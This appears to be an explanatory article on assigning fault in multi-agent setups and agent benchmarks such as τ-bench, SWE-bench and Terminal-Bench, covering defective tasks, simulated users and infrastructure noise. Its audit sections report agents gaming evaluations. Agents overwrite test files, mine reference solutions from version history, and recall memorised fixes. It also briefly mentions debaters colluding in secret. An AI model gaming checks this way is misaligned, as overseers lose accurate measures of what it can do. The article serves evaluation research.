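Sharing a goal isn't enough to make two agents count as one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a reward of 1 if both choose 0, a reward of 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is a solution, because neither gains by switching alone. But a single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so a model that treats the two as one agent misses this solution. Treating them as one agent works if each assumes that the other will respond to its choice, because both then choose 1. Whether two agents count as one can therefore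 depend on how they reason about each other.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if the policies of a group's members never respond to changes in any other mechanism, the group can't be a non-trivial agent in any strong mechanised abstraction that preserves the full detail of its inputs.

The condition about inputs is necessary because lumping inputs together can make a fixed policy look adaptive. A complaints desk might always refund complaints made by phone and never those made by email. If some customers switch from email to phone, the desk will refund a larger share of complaints, although its policy hasn't changed. A model that recorded only that a complaint arrived, and not how, would make the desk look as if it had adapted.

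They suggest using such results to check AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. The method would fail if the debaters secretly worked together towards another goal. They have not tested this, and language models will often break the proposition's condition because they respond to what other agents do. Their models also describe settled policies, not agents that are still learning and may never settle.

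### Countries as voters and as agents

To measure collective agency by degree, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Every citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and loses from the world total. The detailed model treats all the citizens as players, and the simple one treats each country as an agent with a utility of the same form:

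$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the country's pollution and *Q* is the world total. The researchers changed citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the countries' utilities, using 1,000 examples, and tested its predictions on 500 more. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any change.

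| Voting method | Average error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country then chooses the level with the highest total utility. A good fit was guaranteed here, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a country utility of exactly the assumed form. The small error comes from estimation and training. The median vote is a better test because its fit wasn't guaranteed. Under the random dictator method, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Part of the error there is unavoidable, because the network couldn't predict who would be chosen.

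### Maps that can fit anything

The flexibility of neural networks raises a serious objection to learned maps like this one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers use causal abstraction to find out which algorithm a neural network implements. They run the network on one input, swap in part of its internal state from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented a given algorithm. They choose which part to swap using a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables.

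Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that gives the right outputs for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They also tested networks that couldn't solve the task. In one experiment, a language model had to complete sentences like one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the next word should be "Juana". With a complicated map, the algorithm matched untrained models with random weights 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model.

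The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. Allowing only simple maps avoids the problem but could miss information that a network stores in a complicated way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows that two models can agree about every intervention while it remains unclear where in the detailed model each simple variable is located, which is often what attribution is meant to establish.

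A team of AI agents is easier to deal with than the inside of a network, because the log already shows which agent took which action. But the objection does apply to the voting experiment. A country's best choice in the simple model is:

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

Once the researchers have estimated $D_c/B_c$, they can reproduce any pollution levels by choosing suitable values of $A_c/B_c$. Their network computed those values for each country from the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, including those in other countries. Its low error on median voting may therefore show mainly that pollution is predictable from preferences, which would be true of many systems that aren't agents. A harder test would allow each country's utility to depend only on its own citizens.

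### Choosing a frame

Even with simple maps, someone has to choose the variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame, which they consider partly arbitrary. They start from the conditions that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Judging whether a system meets any of these four conditions requires a prior choice. A person's boundary might include the stick they are holding. Whether something is the source of an action depends on the variables in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could be said to have that goal. And a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but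 not if only a change in the policy does.

The last choice matters for language-model agents. A model's weights stay the same after training, so the same transcript always gives the same probabilities for its next action. Someone who draws the boundary around the model alone can therefore call it fixed, even though the behaviour of the model and harness together changes during a long run as the model reads new results.

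*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system, and proposes looking at how the system processes information instead. But once a modeller has chosen a frame by fixing the variables and the allowed interventions, whether a merger preserves the right answers is a matter of fact, as doctors who relied on total cholesterol discovered. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as a possible criterion. For someone trying to repair a system, I would also base the choice on which changes they could actually make.

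### One refund desk or two agents

We can merge the support agent and the approver into a single desk that issues a refund without a second check whenever the agent refunds at once and the approver passes it. This happens on 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of runs. Since 10% of records are stale, the merged model gives the correct rate of wrong refunds, 7.2%. It stays correct after any change to the two agents' policies, because only the product of their rates matters.

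To halve the number of wrong refunds, the shop could train the agent to refund at once on only 40% of runs, or make the approver pass only 45% of refunds. The table assumes that after a second query, the agent requests a refund if the customer is owed one.

| Policies | Desk refunds without a second check | Wrong refunds | Re-queries | Correct refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 7.2% | 20% | 81% |
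| More careful agent | 36% | 3.6% | 60% | 81% |
| Stricter approver | 36% | 3.6% | 20% | 40.5% |

If the only outcome that matters is the wrong refund, the two changes are the same change to the desk, and the merger loses nothing. If the shop also counts re-queries, the merger fails in the same way as total cholesterol. A desk that refunds without a second check on 36% of runs might re-query on 60% of runs or on 20%, and the merged model doesn't specify which. The merged model also leaves out that the stricter approver blocks more than half of the refunds that customers are owed. The merger would work again if the shop never changed the approver, because the desk's rate would then determine the agent's.

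A valid merger doesn't necessarily make the desk a collective agent. If the agent and the approver keep to their rates whatever happens to the order records, then by Jørgensen and colleagues' proposition, any agency the desk has is trivial. The support agent's 80% rate also isn't a best response to the goal of preventing wrong refunds, since re-querying has no downside and always works. Jørgensen and colleagues allow looser standards of rationality, which suit language models better, but the desk would still have to behave differently when its circumstances changed.

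In the run being judged, the merged desk is a but-for cause of the wrong refund, with a degree of responsibility of 1. That is enough for a customer or bank that wants to know whether the desk made the mistake. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the agent or make the approver stricter needs the model that represents the two separately.

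## τ-bench: dividing fault between agent, simulated user and database

A benchmark score usually treats even more components as one unit than the refund desk example did. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, one model acts as the agent, another plays the customer, and a program supplies the database. If the task fails, the failure counts against the agent, even if the simulated customer or the database caused it.

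### How a conversation becomes a pass or a fail

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an invented shop and 50 for an invented airline. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the database. A model plays the customer, with instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

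When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program calculates the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to a target state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Otherwise each is 0. In Mei Davis's task, the agent must process the return of the water bottle, change nothing else, and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be enough for success. An agent would break the policy but still pass if it processed the return without asking the customer to confirm.

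The check compares only the final state with the target, so it can't show why the two differ. If the simulated Mei Davis forgot her preference and asked for the exchange, an agent that did as she asked would fail. It would also fail if she ended the conversation too early, or if the target was wrong.

Some of the customer's behaviour can arguably count against the agent, since dealing with customers is its job. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) points out that good agents, unlike poor ones, ask clarifying questions when a user leaves something out. In an example from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, a customer falsely claims that the airline cancelled a flight. The model gemma-4-E2B-it offers a voucher worth 15,000 yen without looking up the flight, which it could have done. Blaming the agent is harder to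 justify when the simulated customer departs from its own instructions, because the agent has no way of knowing what they were.

### What repeated trials show about chance

Yao and colleagues also introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and succeeds on *c* of them, the estimate is:

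$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds on three of four attempts gets 3/4 for *k* = 1, 3/6 for *k* = 2, 1/4 for *k* = 3 and 0 for *k* = 4.

Sierra, the company that developed *τ-bench*, reports on the leaderboard in the benchmark's repository that GPT-4o solved 42.0% of the airline tasks in one attempt. The rate fell to 27.3% when two attempts both had to succeed, 22.0% for three and 20.0% for four. If every task had the same 42% chance of success, only about 3% (0.42⁴) would be solved four times in a row. The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The drop from 42% to 20% also shows that on many tasks the result varied between attempts.

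But pass^k doesn't show where that variation came from. A database in the same state always gives the same reply to the same call, while the agent and the customer both sample their messages randomly. If a task succeeds on two attempts out of four, either of them could have caused the difference. Repeating the customer's messages word for word wouldn't solve this because, as Chong and colleagues note, fixed messages stop fitting the conversation once the agent replies differently.

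Repeated runs also can't show why a task fails every time. The task may be too hard for the agent, or its target state may be wrong.

### Defective airline tasks

Wrong target states are common. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of a project on agent reliability, lists known problems with grading or task descriptions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some descriptions are ambiguous, and some tasks ask for changes to flights on dates that have already passed. Some target states contradict the policy, for example by including a flight cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent has to break the rules to pass those tasks.

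Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the 24 defective tasks. The highest score is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks. One agent seems to have had three attempts at each task, while the others had five. It scored 21.3% on the full set and 32.1% on the cleaned one, which correspond to 32 passes in 150 attempts and 25 in 78. If both scores come from the same runs, the agent passed only 7 of its 72 attempts at the defective tasks.

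The agent's behaviour didn't change between those two scores, but its apparent failure rate fell from 79% to 68%. Cleaning made a larger difference at the top of the leaderboard, where agents were solving most of the sound tasks. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every defective one would have scored 52% on the full set.

### Customers with tools, and corrected tasks

Sierra has since released two major revisions. In its *τ²-bench* announcement, Sierra wrote that errors by simulated users make it "difficult to disentangle agent mistakes from simulation noise". In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce those errors by adding a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. For example, if the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the customer does so on a simulated phone. The phone's state limits what the customer can plausibly report.

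To measure the improvement, two annotators reviewed each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both agent and customer. They found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. GPT-4.1 failed 26% of retail attempts in the main experiments. If the 12% rate also applies there, the customer made success impossible in nearly half of those failures. This estimate is rough because the annotators found such errors in only six retail conversations.

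Barres and colleagues also tested agents without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and direct control of the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than with a customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. These differences measure how much working through another party lowers the success rate. They don't isolate the customer's share of the fault, because removing the customer removes both its mistakes and the agent's need to explain each step.

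The next version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, came out in March 2026, according to Barres. It corrected wrong target states and ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, using an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic and others. *SABER*, related work at Amazon by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), found that each additional deviation in a step that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail ones. The audit therefore matters because an error in the target state can make a run fail because of one correct change to the database.

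Some defects remained, and Yano and colleagues repaired 18 of the 164 airline and retail tasks when they made the Japanese version. In two airline tasks, the customer's instructions didn't specify how to receive a refund, so the agent had to guess which method the target state contained. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% in English and 77.8% in Japanese on the six repaired airline tasks, although its score on the unchanged airline tasks fell from 95.1% to 85.4%.

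They also found an error that favoured agents. When an agent repeatedly sent an empty reply or a malformed tool call, the scoring program treated this as an infrastructure fault and dropped the attempt. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline attempts with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. With those attempts counted as failures, it scored 28.7%.

Yano and colleagues' results from October 2026 show how far agents have improved since GPT-4o. The versions differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

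| Model | Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 42.0% | 60.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | English, corrected scoring | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | English, corrected scoring | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | J-tau | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |

### Changing only the customer

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured the simulated customer's influence directly. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and had seven different models play the customer. The agent's average score across four domains ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its score on airline tasks ranged from 64% to 92%. Each task was run only once with each customer model, so chance accounts for some of the spread, but probably not for all 28 points on airline tasks. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o as the agent, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the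 agent's score on retail tasks differed by nearly nine points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the customer.

The spread on airline tasks is about as large as the gap between strong and mediocre agents on many leaderboards. A comparison of two agents therefore means little if different models played their customers. Even when the same model plays the customer, the score measures only how well an agent works with that customer.

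Jain and Sandhu also had a language model check whether the customers followed their instructions. In 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed, the customer had broken at least one. The most common violation was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the pass rate, but in successful runs the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average. Some of the credit for those passes belongs to the customer, who did part of the agent's information gathering. In another successful run, the customer claimed to be switching off airplane mode but never used the tool to do it. These judgments have had only a limited check by one author, and the model that made them also wrote the criteria.

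A simulated customer can follow its instructions and still be unrealistic. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 1,000 real chatbot conversations. It found user behaviour such as vague requests, invented details or changes of goal in 22.6% of them. Nearly all of the 19 models they tested did worse when simulated users behaved this way.

### One label for each failure

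Sierra's repository includes a tool that uses a language model to read a failed run and assign fault to the user, the agent or the environment. It also assigns one of four fault types: the agent completed only part of the goal, used the wrong tool, used the wrong arguments or took an unintended action. Sierra warns that the labels may be inaccurate.

A single label can help an engineer decide where to look first, but it hides any fault that two parties share. Suppose a customer gives the wrong order number and the agent cancels that order without checking what it contains. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, but labeling it "user" or "agent" leaves the other party's mistake out of the count.

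Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* reports that people also agree poorly on labels for whole runs. In its study of about 50 failed τ-bench runs, expert annotators agreed most when they commented on individual steps in their own words. τ²-bench has moved toward reviewing individual steps. Its newer review prompt, described in *SEATauBench* (2026), instructs a model to record the responsible party, severity and turn for each error, so the review can record errors by both the agent and the user in one run.

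Yano and colleagues gave each failure only one main label, but their results show what information such labels can add to a score. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the failures of two agents on J-tau, with GLM-5.2 playing the customer for both. The table combines results from all three domains.

| Agent | Passed | Agent at fault | Customer at fault | Evaluation at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 749 | 34 | 43 | 8 |
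| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 745 | 60 | 19 | 10 |

The two agents passed almost the same number of attempts, but the judge attributed nearly twice as many failures to Qwen as to GLM. If the labels are right, GLM was the better agent, but simulated users caused more of its failures than of Qwen's.

One experiment partly tests the labels. Most of the customer's errors were ending the conversation too early, so Yano and colleagues gave the customer its general guidelines in English, which it followed more closely than the Japanese ones. On retail tasks with GLM as the agent, failures blamed on the customer fell from 36 to 12 and passes rose from 279 to 305, as one would expect if the customer had caused those failures.

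With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, failures attributed to the customer fell from 15 to 8, but passes went from 259 to 258 and failures attributed to the agent rose from 61 to 70. Chance may explain part of this, since the runs were separate. This weaker agent might also have failed some of the same tasks even with a better customer. A "user" label identifies a mistake by the customer, but finding out whether the mistake changed the result requires changing the customer's behaviour and running the task again.

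### The wrong refund under end-state grading

In the refund example, the target state contains a refund only if the customer is owed one. The wrong refund leaves the database in a state that doesn't match the target, so the run fails. The order tool and the approver are not scored, so only the agent's score falls.

Over many runs, end-state grading also counts other results for or against the agent. As before, suppose the customer is owed a refund whenever the record is current, and the agent requests the refund even if it re-queries first.

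| What happens | Share of runs | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Customer receives a refund they are owed | 81.0% | Pass |
| Approver blocks a refund the customer is owed | 9.0% | Fail |
| Wrong refund goes out | 7.2% | Fail |
| Agent re-queries and finds the record is stale | 2.0% | Pass |
| Agent refunds on a stale record, but the approver blocks it | 0.8% | Pass |

The agent scores 83.8%. More than half of its failures are refunds that the approver wrongly blocked, which the agent could not have prevented. But it also gets credit for the 0.8% of runs in which the approver caught its mistake.

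An agent that always re-queried would score 91%, and its pass^4 would be 0.91⁴, or 69%. Because the approver's decisions vary, the agent would look unreliable even though it never made a mistake. The score also depends on which records the test's designers include. τ-bench's databases don't vary at random, so each task would have either a stale record or a current one. The original agent would score 28% if every record were stale and 90% if none were.

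Sierra's tool would have to give the run being judged a single label. "Environment" would fit the stale record, and "agent" would fit the hasty refund. Neither label neatly fits the approver, which is an agent but not the one under test. None of the four fault types describes a check that the agent never made. "Took an unintended action" comes closest, but an engineer relying on it would look at the refund request instead of the missing second query.

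## Audits of failed runs: broken tasks, wrong graders and unstable machines

τ-bench is not the only benchmark whose faults count against the agent. Researchers who reviewed failed runs on other benchmarks found tasks that nobody could complete, graders that rejected correct work, and machines that ran out of memory before the agent had written any code.

These audits distinguish difficulties in the world from defects in the evaluation. An agent's failure to navigate a confusing website menu should count against it, because its users will need it to handle such menus. But if a grader rejects a correct answer because of its wording, the failure is not evidence of what the agent can do.

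### A review of 150 recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. These benchmarks test agents that click, type and read the screen as a person would. The researchers did not run any agents themselves but used public recordings that included the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. They drew failures from different agents in turn, or from different applications in the desktop benchmark OSWorld, so that no single agent or application dominated the sample.

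Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, each gave every run one of four verdicts:

- *Genuine failure*: the agent did not complete the task, and a human grader would also reject its work.
- *Evaluator false negative*: the agent completed the task, but the grader rejected the result.
- *Broken task*: the instructions were impossible to follow, the reference answer was out of date, or the environment blocked completion.
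- *Unclear*: the recording did not contain enough evidence to decide.

Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's. These were all 74 runs where the models disagreed about the verdict or the kind of mistake, and 30 where they agreed. When the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues used the label both models had given.

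They concluded that 23 of the 150 runs marked as failures were mislabeled (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4–22.0%). The grader had rejected a success in 16 runs (10.7%, interval 6.7–16.6%), and the task was broken in seven (4.7%, interval 2.3–9.3%). Another five were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | Grader wrong | Task broken | Unclear | Wrong failures |
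|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses, page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answers against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten on a books forum, that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. In an AssistantBench run, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA, a test to block automated visitors, from Google. An OSWorld task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had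 no battery data.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. By the same statistical method, WorkArena's zero errors in 24 runs are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena's five errors in 23 runs with a rate of 10% to 42%.

A wrong grader and a broken task also require different corrections. Suppose an agent passes 40 of every 100 runs, and its failures contain errors in the proportions that Dong and colleagues found. Correcting the grader turns 6.4 of the 60 failures into passes. Excluding broken tasks removes another 2.8 failures from the total, since they don't show whether the agent would have succeeded. The score rises from 40% to 46.4 out of 97.2, or about 48%.

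The confidence intervals account for chance in which runs were sampled, but not for uncertainty about the labels. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share labelled as wrong failures ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of those runs, although the set was unusually hard because it included every run on which the models disagreed. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight grader errors instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten.

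The most common mistake among the 122 genuine failures was repeating an action that had no effect, which happened in 36 of them. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The agent could see that nothing had changed and try something else, so this counts as its own failure, even though a button that does nothing might look like a fault in the environment.

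People who build benchmarks can blame the agent too readily. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether agents can revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders, 24 of which caused them to reject good work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

### Passes that agents did not earn

Dong and colleagues did not sample any passing runs, so their audit cannot show how often agents receive credit they did not earn. The 48% estimate therefore assumes that every pass was correct.

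Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for errors that wrongly fail agents and errors that wrongly pass them. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist centers on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade indicates success. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

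On τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent used for comparison. The tasks it passed involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database for these tasks is the unchanged one, so a grader that checks only the database gives a reasoned refusal and an empty reply the same score.

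Other benchmarks had different loopholes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which grades programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape or memory layout, and overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws, one grader searched the database log for a delay command without checking that the database had run it, which raised scores by 32.5 points.

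Zhu and colleagues also found that website changes since OSWorld's release had broken 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. This lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by an estimated 28 points on that part of the benchmark.

WebArena rejected some correct answers in Dong and colleagues' sample, but Zhu and colleagues found that it also accepted answers padded with irrelevant material, and that the model it used as a judge accepted empty replies on some tasks. They estimated that such errors raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Reviewing only failures or only passes would therefore give a misleading picture of whether WebArena's scores were too low or too high. The two studies examined different runs, so their figures can't be combined into a net error.

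In a larger audit of passes, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models review 3,810 passing runs. They presumed each pass legitimate unless a judge found evidence against it. They distinguished graders that accept poor work from agents that exploit the test. They counted an exploit only where the run showed how the agent did it, that the agent meant to do it, and that it affected the grade. In one common exploit, the benchmark left the reference solution accessible in a repository's version history, and the agent chose to find and use it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, such exploits became more common over several generations of models before falling sharply in the latest ones.

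### Tasks that no agent passes

Developers of hard benchmarks want tasks that current agents can't complete, but a broken task has the same 0% pass rate as a hard one. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in records from the production of Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. The records cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 attempts. There were 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed.

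Besides ordinary attempts, the records include three kinds of control. One runs the author's reference solution, which the grader should accept. Another submits an empty solution, which it should reject. In the third, the researchers tell an agent to pass by any available route, to find out whether it can get around the grader. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues then put every unpassed task through a series of checks, and gave it the label of the first one that applied:

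| Order | Check | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| 2 | Infrastructure faults cause at least half of ordinary failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| 3 | Independent evidence shows that an agent can pass by bypassing the grader | Passable only by exploit | 4 |
| 4 | The reference solution has run at least once and always passed | Certified unsolved | 78 |
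| 5 | None of the above | Solvability uncertain | 21 |

The order affects the counts. If a task had both a broken reference solution and an unreliable server, only the broken solution would appear in the table.

Two tasks with a 0% pass rate show why the checks are necessary. Agents failed *iron-codex* in all 33 attempts, although the reference solution passed and the agents typically produced about 275,000 tokens of work per attempt. All 18 attempts at *pipeline-tied-weights* ended in infrastructure faults before the agent had done anything substantial, so they provide no evidence about what agents can do.

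Even the 78 certified tasks may not be genuinely hard. For 53 of them, the only evidence that the task can be solved is a single run of the reference solution. The grader might still reject other correct solutions. Agents might also have spent their time installing software and never reached the intended problem. To find such cases, *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) recommends comparing what the task's author expected to be hard with what went wrong in the failed runs. Bercovich, who also worked on the Terminal-Bench study, complains that some authors take a task that agents can solve and delete words from the instructions until agents fail.

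Auditors can't tell a faulty task from a hard one by its pass rate. Among the proposals that Terminal-Bench's reviewers rejected, those with ambiguous or incomplete instructions had an average pass rate of 17%, and those that were broken or behaved inconsistently averaged 18%. Proposals rejected as too easy averaged 64%.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited an earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*). Repairing them raised some of the 19 agents' scores by as much as 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking. Defects that affect every agent alike may therefore do little harm to a comparison, even though they make the scores a poor estimate of how much agents can do.

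### Programming tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. For each one, an agent receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released it in 2024, after engineers reviewed an earlier benchmark to remove unfair problems. It became a standard measure of progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems: 35.5% had tests that required details of the solution that the description left open, 18.8% had tests that checked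 for features the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. An agent that fixes the fault but gives the function another name fails. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three faults. The problem description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

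The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It corresponds to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, though the 362 problems outside the difficult group may also have flaws. An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement.

Models can also pass flawed problems because they already know the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. A model that had memorised the missing requirement would look better at programming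 than an equally able model that hadn't.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher together identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. This time the faults included tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass.

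If OpenAI's estimate is right, an agent that solved every sound task in SWE-Bench Pro and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so the leading model would have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests may explain some of those passes, and the exploits Luo and colleagues found may explain others.

### Machines that run out of memory

A coding agent usually works in a *container*, an isolated environment with a limited share of a computer's memory and processors. If the agent exceeds the memory limit, the system shuts the container down and the run fails.

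Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model, one harness and six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each container the benchmark's recommended resources and shut it down as soon as it used more. The loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring agents on a leaderboard.

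Fewer crashes explain only part of the increase in the success rate. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that setting and unlimited resources, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory.

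Most of the crashes under the strictest setting fail the but-for test, because the result would have been the same without them. Counting crashes therefore overstates how many successes the machine prevented.

Memory limits can also favour one agent's approach over another's. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents first install a large collection of data-science software, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. If the benchmark's developers state the limit and enforce it equally, it is reasonable to test whether agents can work within it. But if one laboratory enforces it strictly and another doesn't, the difference between their scores is partly due to their machines.

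Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. It advises scepticism about differences between agents of less than 3 points unless their setups match. Time limits matter too. Buchanan and colleagues found that changing the harness around the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap.

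The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose new limits for version 4.0, including eight hours for every task. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Under their new rules, everyone must rerun the benchmark after any change to the agent's environment, because different resources could lead an agent to act differently. If only the grader changes, they can regrade existing runs, since a new grader doesn't affect what the agent already did.

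### A blocked website and a flaky tool

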